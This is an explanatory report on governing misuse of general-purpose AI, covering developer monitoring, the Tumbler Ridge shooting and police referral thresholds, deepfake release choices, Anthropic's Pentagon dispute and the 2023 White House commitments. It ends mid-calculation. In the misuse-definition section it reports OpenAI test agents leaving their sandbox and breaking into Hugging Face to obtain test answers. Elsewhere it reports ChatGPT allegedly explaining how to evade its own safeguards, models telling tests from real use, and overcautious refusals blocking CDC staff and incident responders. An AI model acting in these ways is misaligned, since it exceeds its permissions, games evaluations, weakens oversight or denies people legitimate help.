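# Regulating misuse of AI when governance relies mainly on developers' good intentions

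## Misuse of general AI tools and the points where it can be restrained

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) occurs when a person or organisation uses an AI tool to cause harm or break the law. It differs from an accident, where nobody intended harm, and from cases where the system acts against its user's instructions. The hardest questions concern tools built on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. One such model can draft a letter, fix a computer program, explain a chemical reaction or imitate a bank's customer service desk, and its maker cannot foresee every use.

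Some people use general-purpose AI to commit crimes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), produced with help from more than a hundred independent experts, describes scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery as well-documented uses. It also finds that criminal groups and state-associated attackers use general-purpose AI in their operations. There is very little systematic data on how often this happens or how much damage it does. Preventing misuse depends largely on the conduct of developers, the companies that train models and decide how to release them. Their risk management remains mostly voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of it by law.

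### Four test cases

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines misuse a little more narrowly, as a user intentionally instructing the system to do harm, against the developer's intent. The condition about the developer's intent suits a company planning its own defences, but a definition for public policy has to leave it out. Otherwise, using a model to write blackmail letters would not count as misuse if the developer did not object.

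A fraudster who has a chatbot write a phishing email, which poses as a message from a trusted sender to obtain a password or a payment, is clearly misusing the chatbot. Yet the text need not contain anything criminal. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Mapping AI Policy* that generating phishing emails takes the same capacity as drafting ordinary marketing copy. A company's security staff might even request an identical email to test which of their colleagues click on it.

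A student revising for a toxicology exam and a poisoner could both ask a model, in the same words, how a certain poison stops the heart, and it would give them the same answer. The exchanges differ only in what each person intends to do next, and that intention makes the poisoner's exchange misuse.

A chatbot that tells a patient to take the wrong dose of a medicine has caused harm without any misuse. The patient wanted a correct answer and so did the developer. The *International AI Safety Report* accordingly files misleading advice under malfunctions, apart from malicious use. The harm may well be worse than that of a phishing email, but banning or vetting users would do nothing about it, because there is no bad actor to stop. (If the seller of a sham cure sets up a chatbot to recommend it, the case becomes misuse again.)

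The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is harder to classify. In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards, the measures that block, detect or limit misuse, for the test. The models ran as agents, carrying out long series of actions without a person approving each one. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet, but they got online and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July. OpenAI's fuller account a month later, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) agrees on that point. Staff had prompted the models to attack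 test targets, not Hugging Face.

The attack on Hugging Face was not misuse, because OpenAI was both the developer and the user and did not want the attack in either role. Shah and colleagues would call it misalignment, their term for a system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. The logs OpenAI published fit that label reasonably well. In one, an agent describes the intrusion as "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning and then returns to the goal.

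The label matters in practice because account bans and identity checks work on users outside the company, and this attack involved none. A rule that took effect only at release would not have covered it either, since the model that drove most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. Fixing misalignment would not fix misuse, because a system that reliably does what its user wants will also do it for a poisoner. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for making AI systems follow human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse by future systems, although they think techniques without this side effect are possible in principle.

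### Intent is mostly out of sight

After the break-in, Hugging Face's staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyze, and they first tried using leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team instead used an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement.

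This is one company's experience, and the requests were unusually alarming because they contained real attack code. Hugging Face also said that it was not arguing against safeguards. Still, the filters' error hurt the defender, and the chemistry question produces the same confusion.

A few outputs are harmful no matter who asks for them. The clearest example is child sexual abuse material, which a developer can refuse to produce without knowing anything about the user. Curl and Rozenshtein think such cases are rare. They observe that even a detailed discussion of virology may help someone make a weapon or a vaccine, depending on who is reading.

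### Rules that need a known use

Most safety law avoids the problem of intent by regulating products according to their purpose. Medicines regulators assess whether a drug treats a stated condition at a stated dose. Cars are crash-tested on the assumption that people will drive them on roads, and guns are licensed on the assumption that they are for shooting. A general-purpose AI model has no specific purpose on which to base such rules.

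Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that general-purpose AI is harder to regulate than AI built for a single task. A single-task system, such as one that screens job applicants, has a defined input and a defined result, so an evaluator can compare its decisions with known outcomes. Such systems also tend to raise the same concerns, chiefly unfairness and lack of explanation, which regulators can write rules about. A general-purpose model might write children's stories in one product and legal documents in another, and the concerns these uses raise have little in common. The uses do share technical features, namely the size of the model and the computing power used to train it, but these are poor guides to harm, even though they are easy to measure. Rules based on them are, in the paper's phrase, "broad in scope, but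 shallow in substance".

They advise regulating uses and consequences, and regulating models by technical features only as a last resort. They set three conditions for the exception: rules aimed at uses must be impractical, the risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself, and the benefits must outweigh the harms. This leaves more room for rules on models than it may seem to, because the gravest kinds of misuse, such as help with biological weapons, plausibly meet all three conditions, though routine fraud does not. Much of the argument over regulating models is about how many risks meet them.

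### From training to victim

Many actors help build and supply a model before anyone can misuse it. Curl and Rozenshtein count seven groups of actors between the silicon chip and the end user, and one company can belong to several groups. Google, for instance, rents out computing power, trains models and sells applications.

| Link | Who could act | What they know | When they can act |
|---|---|---|---|
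| Training | Chip makers, cloud companies, the developer | Amount of computing power, identity of the customer, early test results | Before harm |
| Release | The developer | What the model can do in tests | Before harm |
| Hosting | Whoever runs the model on its servers | Accounts, requests and answers | Before or during harm |
| Deployment | The organisation that builds the model into a product | The product's purpose and customers | Before or during harm |
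| Use | The user, and the marketplaces and networks the user relies on | The user knows the intent; platforms see orders and posts | Before or during harm |
| Victim | The victim, police, courts | The damage, often without the tool or the culprit | Mostly after harm |

Controls at the early links in the AI supply chain are strong, but they barely distinguish harmful uses from beneficial ones. Nvidia designs between 80 and 95 per cent of AI chips, by Curl and Rozenshtein's figures, which gives governments a bottleneck they can use. However, a limit on chip sales affects medical research as much as weapons research. Cloud companies know somewhat more about how computing is used. They already meter each customer's computing for billing, and they can cut a customer off at once. Identity checks can tell them who is training a model, but not what its eventual users will ask.

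When a developer releases a model, it has the best available evidence about the model's risks, but it still has to guess. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which records those decisions, also warns that test results do not reliably predict real-world outcomes and that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. For an open-weight model, release is the developer's last chance to act, because nobody can recall the files. Users can also remove the safeguards more easily and run the model without monitoring.

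If a model stays on a company's servers, the company receives users' requests and can refuse them. It can also notice when one account asks for four hundred versions of the same letter from a bank. The company has to infer the user's purpose, but it has a lot of evidence for doing so.

A deployer, an organisation that builds someone else's model into its own product or work, knows the setting even better. A mortgage lender's chatbot has no need to write malicious code, so the lender can confine it to mortgages. Curl and Rozenshtein rate deployers among the most promising targets for regulation, partly because agencies for medical devices, road safety and employment already have powers over them. That seems optimistic for deliberate misuse, because a fraudster can switch to a less restricted product.

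Responsibility is also hard to assign here. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) distinguishes between companies that train a model further on their own data, companies that embed it in a finished system, and organisations that use the system professionally. Teichmann argues that duties should depend on factors including control and the ability to foresee harm. Wang and colleagues think this would be difficult to apply because once a second company has retrained and adapted a model, nobody can cleanly separate the result into its parts. A court would have to work out who made which changes.

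Users who intend harm know more about it than anyone else involved, and could prevent it by stopping. A legal principle favours putting responsibility on whoever can avoid a harm at the lowest cost, which for deliberate misuse is the user. But only the prospect of punishment restrains such users, and the likelihood of getting caught deters far more than the severity of the sentence. Anonymous and foreign users face little risk of being caught. They may still need other people's services, such as a marketplace to buy a chemical for a poisoning or a social network to find an audience for propaganda. These services are therefore the last place to intercept many harms, but they handle billions of transactions and can seldom tell whether AI played any part.

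Victims are the last point at which misuse can be restrained, and they are usually the last to learn of it. They can prepare by repairing software flaws or confirming payment requests by telephone. Curl and Rozenshtein prefer stronger defences to restrictions on AI wherever defences exist. Otherwise, victims depend on remedies after the event.

Acting early matters most when the harm can't be undone, as with a death or an intimate image that has spread. But it requires lawmakers to predict misuse, and a rule broad enough to catch misuse of a tool with countless uses will also catch many legitimate ones. Waiting lets courts and legislators learn from real cases, but only after people have been harmed. The two approaches also put the financial burden on different people. Developers pay for prevention and pass the cost on to customers, whereas a victim who must sue has to find a lawyer first,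 and many losses are too small to justify one.

### Who has to act

Several arrangements can get an actor in this chain to act. Under self-regulation, companies write, apply and judge their own rules. One example is a usage policy, the contract terms that prohibit certain uses of a model, which the company can rewrite at will. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no statute requires a company to make or keep. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with such a promise but cannot fine the company for breaking it.

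A statutory duty is an obligation set by law and backed by penalties. In 2025, for example, California and New York passed laws that require large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Liability, the legal obligation to compensate someone for harm, takes effect afterwards, but the prospect of paying can make a company careful beforehand. It is uncertain how far liability extends to general tools. Courts rarely hold anyone liable for unforeseeable harm, and Wang and colleagues note that telephone makers are not liable for crimes that people arrange by telephone.

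Criminal law already applies to misuse of general AI tools. Fraud, hacking and abuse are crimes whatever tool the offender uses, and legislators have started to close gaps in the law, such as the one around AI-made intimate images.

Some law already applies to misuse, but at several links in the chain the only actor able to prevent the harm has no legal duty to do so. The fraudster has a legal duty not to cause it and ignores that duty, and the victim finds out too late. The company running the model could have refused the request, but in many places no statute requires it even to check. Curl and Rozenshtein's survey, which deals mainly with the United States, shows the same pattern at other links. Identity checks on buyers of sensitive goods are partial and voluntary, as is the screening of suspicious jobs on platforms for casual work, and requirements for cloud companies to identify foreign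 customers are still changing. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) addresses the problem directly, but it is a set of draft guidelines written mainly for developers. The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires developers of models that pose what it calls systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk.

The lack of a duty does not by itself justify creating one. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that a rule nobody can enforce may be worse than none, since it burdens the companies that comply and gives everyone else the illusion of oversight. A duty to prevent misuse can only be as effective as its bearer's ability to see how the tool is used. While a model stays on company servers, the developer can often see this better than anyone except the user.

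## How developers restrict and monitor their own users

A developer that runs a model on its own servers has several chances to stop a harmful request. Its contract forbids some uses, and it trains the model to refuse them. Software scans what users type, and when it flags an account, staff may read the conversations, close the account and, in rare cases, call the police. The company mostly decides for itself how strict to be at each stage.

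### From usage policy to police referral

A company can write different usage policies for different customers. Anthropic does this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit the company brought. Ordinary users of its model, Claude, agree not to use it for applications that Anthropic considers it unready for. The policy for military customers is looser and allows offensive cyber operations. OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT forbid sexual exploitation, the promotion of violence and support for suicide or self-harm, according to Turki's *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (2026). A policy gives the company grounds to close an account, but it does not stop a user who is willing to break it.

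Developers also train their models to refuse certain requests. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes ChatGPT refusing to help a user associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, a request that looks much more like ordinary office work.

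Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from staff at the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with the government and its contractors to adjust the agency's access. A graduate student with the same questions probably couldn't get such an adjustment.

Separate software checks the traffic between user and model. OpenAI scans content in real time, and Anthropic's commercial safeguards can sometimes intervene during a conversation. The software catches some of what the model lets through and flags activity for staff to examine.

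At OpenAI those staff decide whether the user broke the policy and whether the case warrants a call to the police, according to a letter to Canada's AI minister from Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy. A breach is enough for a ban, but a referral requires far more. In 2025 OpenAI required signs of "credible and imminent" planning.

A banned user can try to open another account. OpenAI has a system that looks for users who return after a ban, but it does not always find them.

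OpenAI describes some of the misuse it detects in periodic updates on malicious uses, which is how the Chinese case became known. These updates are useful evidence of what people attempt, but they cover only detected cases, so they cannot show how many attempts the company missed. They also don't establish how often staff close an innocent person's account, or whether a banned propagandist switched to another company's model. Estimating missed attempts would require a different method, such as having outsiders plant test requests or having staff read a random sample of conversations that raised no alarm. Random sampling would be more informative, but staff would have to read the private conversations of people who had given no cause for suspicion.

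Basic figures on referrals are also missing. In his column *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) asks for companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and their yearly totals of disclosures to the police. He was writing about a case in which a government minister had to summon executives to a meeting to find out what their safety rules were.

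### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in the town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a victim's lawsuit quoted in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). *The Tumbler Ridge Tragedy Reveals Canada's AI Regulation Failure* (Bélisle-Pipon, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees knew about the account and some of them wanted to contact the police. Company leaders decided against it, Mother Jones (2026) reports, because they judged that the conversations did not meet the company's threshold of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

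Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five children and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself. About 25 other people were injured.

OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting. The public learned of the earlier ban about ten days later from press reports, including Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI found the second account only after the shooter's name became public, and passed that to the police too. Canadian ministers called the company's executives to Ottawa, and O'Leary's letter followed on 26 February.

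O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for calling the police, after taking advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Reviewers had previously looked for credible and imminent planning. The new criteria allow for the possibility that a user is dangerous without ever mentioning a target, a weapon or a date to the chatbot. O'Leary added that OpenAI would refer the June account to the police if it discovered the account today.

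O'Leary said the work with those experts began "several months ago", which would be before the shooting. O'Leary did not say exactly when the new criteria took effect, or whether anyone reviewed the accounts OpenAI had banned under the old ones. If the criteria changed before February, such a review could have identified Van Rootselaar in time.

OpenAI also promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks on how sensitive its software is to signs of violence. In April Sam Altman, its chief executive, told the town he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

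OpenAI alone decided what its software should look for, who should read the flagged conversations, and what threshold to set for calling the police. It judged that this case fell short of the threshold, which it later changed. Canadian law required none of this. Bélisle-Pipon, a health ethicist at Simon Fraser University, points out that two bills which might have imposed duties died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, leaving a voluntary code without penalties. Canada's privacy law allowed but did not require companies to disclose personal information in an emergency that threatened someone's life. Its drafters had clear-cut crises in mind, whereas a chatbot conversation offers only hints of one.

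OpenAI has also kept most of the evidence to itself. British Columbia sued the company in California in September 2026, in one of several lawsuits over the shooting, and the province's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to hand over the shooter's chat history, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. An American journalist obtained some of the conversations, which indicate that ChatGPT gave the shooter instructions for getting around its safeguards, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*. If so, both the model's trained refusals and the referral failed.

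The province says a single phone call to the police could have prevented the killings. That is possible, but the police would have received a report of violent talk eight months beforehand, and nobody can know what they would have found or had the power to do. The ban was a poor response to the danger that worried the staff because, as Bélisle-Pipon observes, it left a person with violent ideas cut off from anyone who might have intervened.

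### Why most alarms are false

A company that reported every warning sign would report mostly harmless users, because so few people plan violence. Suppose that a chatbot has 1 billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning violence, and that the company's detector catches 90 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would raise 900 true alarms and about 1,000,000 false ones. Only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real, even though the detector is right about 99.9 per cent of the people it examines.

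This is the base-rate problem. The share of alarms that are real depends on how common the behaviour is (the base rate, *b*) as well as on the detector's hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f*:

share of real alarms = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Here *b* is one in a million, so the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Catching every planner would add 100 true alarms and barely change the share of alarms that are real. For even half of them to be real, the company would have to cut false alarms to about nine per ten million innocent users, around a thousandth of the rate assumed above.

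Human reviewers help considerably. Suppose they forward 90 per cent of the real cases they receive and only 1 per cent of the false ones.

| Stage | People planning violence | Everyone else | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After the software | 900 | about 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| After human review | 810 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 13 |

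At ten minutes a case, the reading would take about 167,000 hours, roughly a year's work for ninety people, which a company with a billion users can afford. The greater harm would be to the million people whose private conversations a stranger had read needlessly, and to the 10,000 who might then get a visit from the police. The process would also miss 190 of the 1,000 planners.

The numbers are invented, and the calculation for human review is probably too optimistic because it is based on reviewers and the software making different mistakes. Both read the same text, and both may well mistake a crime novelist's research for misuse.

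These points do little to justify OpenAI's decision in June 2025 not to contact the police. The base rate is a strong argument against forwarding raw alarms, but people had already reviewed Van Rootselaar's case after the software flagged it, and some of them wanted to contact the police. To judge whether the threshold was reasonable, an outsider would need to know how many cases reached that stage in an ordinary month and what became of them. OpenAI could easily refer twenty such cases, but its caution would look much more sensible if there were twenty thousand.

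### Privacy and a duty to report

Geist opposes making companies report more of what users type. Geist distinguishes rules about a chatbot's answers from rules that make a company watch its users and call the police more readily, which would expose people to police investigations "or worse". Geist argues that the same logic would also cover the e-mails, text messages and stored documents that technology companies handle. In Geist's view, OpenAI should be judged by whether it had a sound process and followed it.

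*Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, a companion piece by Geist, argues against extending Canada's lapsed online harms bill to chatbots. The bill exempted private messages and stated that platforms need not search for harmful content, with a narrow exception for child sexual abuse. The justice department relied on both limits when it argued that the bill respected constitutional rights. A conversation with a chatbot has no audience, so it is far more like a private message than a public post. Covering it would mean removing the protections that made the bill defensible.

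Others doubt that leaving the law unchanged protects privacy. In an interview for *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears* (Osman, 2026), Taylor Owen of McGill University notes that companies already monitor conversations without regulation, and that the public does not know how or on what terms. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, would bring chatbots under the law but thinks the government would have to define the reporting threshold very narrowly. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, is closer to Geist and expects governments that can demand personal information to keep finding reasons to do so.

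Bélisle-Pipon wants binding thresholds, and compares AI companies' position to that of therapists. Under the Tarasoff principle, therapists must give warning when a patient poses a credible threat to an identifiable person, even though this breaches confidentiality. Content moderators generally lack a therapist's training in distinguishing a fantasy from a plan, so Bélisle-Pipon proposes that companies send worrying cases to an independent body of threat assessors, who would decide whether to involve the police.

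Owen seems right that a duty to report what staff have already read and judged dangerous need not involve new surveillance, but it would change the company's incentives. If a company faces a penalty for each case it fails to report, the safe course is to report every doubtful one, which would add to the 10,000 false referrals in the example. The company could also review conversations less closely so that it has less to report. Independent assessors would spare many innocent people a visit from armed officers, but they would still receive those people's private conversations.

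Publishing standards and yearly figures, as Geist demands, would cost less and be less intrusive, and anyone setting a sensible threshold would need those figures. Publication alone would not have changed the outcome in June 2025, because OpenAI would have published its threshold and then applied it.

### What release choices did to deepfakes

The developer of an open-weight model has no accounts to ban or refer, so its choices before release matter much more. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examines how these choices affect one kind of misuse, fake sexual videos of real people.

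They began with ten families of open-weight video generators, each with more than 10,000 downloads in a month on Hugging Face. They looked through more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups for places where they could count search results, and chose six Reddit forums, the model-sharing site Civitai and an archive of Civitai's models. They then divided each family's share of the hits for sexual material by its share of all other hits. A ratio above 1 means the family is over-represented in sexual material.

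Two model families, Alibaba's Wan 2.x and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion, together accounted for 86 per cent of the hits on the sexual Reddit forums, compared with 40 per cent on the ordinary ones. Wan's ratio was above 1 on all three of the researchers' counts. The researchers also list HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video as disproportionately used for sexual content, but each had a ratio above 1 on only one count. LTX-Video's ratio was 0.04 on Reddit and 2.33 for models on Civitai and its archive, so it is hard to see a pattern in its use.

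Stability AI's older image generators give better evidence of what developers can do. In August 2022 the company released Stable Diffusion with open weights. The training data included pornography, and users could switch off the safety filter. For version 2.0, released three months later, the company filtered adult images out of the training data. Users complained, and a successor called SDXL, released in July 2023, appears to have gone back to unfiltered data. On Civitai, Kamachee and colleagues' searches for sexual images returned at least 179,000 hits for the first version, 128 for version 2.0 and more than 300,000 for SDXL.

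The number of adapted models with a sexual tag fell from 37,075 to 186, but part of that drop reflects how few people used version 2 for anything. The ratio of sexual to other models fell only from 0.49 to 0.20. The filter may itself have caused some of the unpopularity, as one user wrote that people had abandoned the version because it could not produce sexual images. The researchers call the result an association and mention changes in the model's design as another possible cause. Still, the sequence of filtering, collapse and recovery is hard to explain if filtering had no effect.

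The study's measurements are indirect. Search hits measure the number of posts and models, not victims, and most sexual material online is not a fake of a real person. The researchers assume that models popular for making sexual material in general are also popular for making these fakes. They could only use sites that display counts, which excludes closed groups where much of the abuse may happen. Alibaba had reported filtering its training data for Wan, so either its filter was weak or filtering does less for video than for images. The researchers asked Alibaba for details and got no answer. Only one of the ten developers they contacted replied, and its reply was brief.

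Models that run only on their developer's servers can still be misused on a large scale. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, released four months before Stable Diffusion, ran only on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI filtered both requests and images. The researchers know of no large-scale use of it to make fake intimate images of particular people. xAI's Grok also runs on its developer's servers, but in late December 2025, just after the researchers had finished collecting data, people used its image editor to produce as many as 7,751 sexualised images an hour.

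### A customer the developer cannot watch

In Anthropic's dispute with the U.S. Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, the customer has far more power than the supplier. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The policy for their version, Claude Gov, always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks its target without a human decision.

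In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons alone, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers never considered, so requiring use to be lawful offers less protection than it appears to. Anthropic said it did not want to second-guess military operations and offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

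The Department argues that a private company should not be able to forbid the armed forces something that the law allows, because elected leaders answer for those decisions and executives do not. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, also feared that a hostile supplier might disable or alter the model in the middle of a war. He said that Anthropic had expected the Department to telephone for permission if it needed an exception, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Department's position, Thayer (2026) argued more moderately that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about a critical system.

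On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Department would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March.

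Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. It won in California, where Judge Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing. The first statute concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would or could do so. The company cannot change Claude or shut it down once it is running on military systems. Lin also thought it odd that the government had threatened to conscript Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before labeling it a danger.

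On 25 September, a panel of the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's exclusion under the second statute, a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that the Department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s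 Case Next?*, judged that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

In the California case, it was undisputed that Anthropic could not see the Department's requests to Claude. That fact matters more than either judgment for anyone hoping that contracts can restrain a government. Claude Gov's monitoring software gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the software could not block anything. The two prohibitions were, in the words of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, "a purely contractual limit". If an official had broken them, Anthropic would have found out from a leak or a newspaper, if at all.

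Anthropic's real leverage was its ability to refuse a sale, which gives a developer little influence when competitors are willing to sell. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break. Lin's ruling would not change that, since both sides accept that the Department may buy from whomever it likes. If the ruling stands, a developer that refuses such terms can lose only the contract, whereas the Washington decision, if it survives, also lets the Department exclude the developer from its contractors' military work.

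## Voluntary commitments and how far companies keep them

A company that restrains itself alone can lose business to its competitors, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Defense Department. A voluntary commitment is meant to reduce that risk. If all the main competitors publicly make the same promise, each can refuse harmful business without losing it to the others.

No statute makes a company keep a voluntary commitment, so the pressure to keep it has to come from elsewhere. Journalists, researchers and the company's own staff can compare its conduct with its words and embarrass it. Customers can leave, and a bank or hospital may well do so if it learns that its supplier has been careless. Legislators can threaten to pass a law, which gives companies a reason to make voluntary commitments work. All of this depends on someone outside the company finding out what it does.

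### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration persuaded Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to make eight commitments. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

Several of the commitments address misuse. The companies promised red-teaming, in which staff and outsiders attack a model to find out how people could abuse it. They also promised to tell each other and governments about attempts to get round safeguards, to protect the weights (the trained parameters) of unreleased models from theft, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The remaining commitments covered labels for AI-made sound and images, public reports on what models can do, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

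The promises were narrower than they sounded. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limited those that mentioned particular models to models more powerful than any then on the market. They therefore did not cover GPT-4, the model behind the best version of ChatGPT at the time. For companies that joined in September, they covered only models more powerful than the company's own most advanced model.

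The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. Congress has passed no such law. The federal government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments, so they formally still stand. The White House never set up a way to monitor them.

### What sixteen companies could show

Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all sixteen companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. For the promise to "empower" trust and safety teams, for example, a company earned a point if it named such a team and documented that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator.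 They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76 per cent, and the whole group settled the rest. The researchers counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

| Company | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83 |
| Anthropic | 80 |
| Google | 77 |
| Microsoft | 73 |
| Amazon, Meta | 67 |
| IBM | 53 |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50 |
| Cohere | 43 |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37 |
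| Apple | 13 |

The companies' average score is about 52 per cent. The six highest-scoring companies are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes advice on meeting such commitments. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, far more than the companies that joined in September 2023, although both groups had at least fifteen months to publish something.

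Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. Eleven scored zero, and the best three, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, met only two of the three indicators. Companies averaged 34 per cent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and half scored zero. The highest score, 92 per cent for labelling AI-made sound and images, is inflated because companies that made no such models got the points automatically.

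The results on misuse show that publishing a prohibition is much easier than publishing evidence of enforcement. Every company except Apple listed uses it considered inappropriate. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that their red-teaming covered every kind of risk named in the commitments, and only they had an arrangement for giving the government non-public information about their models.

A score of zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Companies have some reason not to describe how they protect model weights, since the details would help a thief. But each security indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so a commitment to protect weights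 is less relevant to them.

Earning a point does not prove much either. Because the commitments did not define success, Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues also could not tell what any company would have done without the promise. For example, all sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, but companies also do this to sell their models.

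The researchers recommend promises that specify the goal and the evidence required, fit each company's role, and can be verified by outsiders. A report from each company six months after signing would have answered many of the questions on which the researchers found no information.

### The gain from breaking a promise

Suppose two companies, A and B, sell similar models and have both promised to restrain misuse. A company that keeps its promise has to pay reviewers and loses some doubtful customers. The table gives the value of each outcome to each company, in arbitrary units.

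| | B restrains misuse | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains misuse** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A stops** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B restrains misuse, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by stopping. If B stops, A gets 1 by continuing and 2 by stopping too. A therefore gains one unit by stopping whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this situation, known as a prisoner's dilemma, both stop and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would have got by keeping their promises.

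A penalty changes the result if the company expects it to cost more than the one unit it gains. The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 15 and a 10 per cent chance of detection, it is

0.10 × 15 = 1.5

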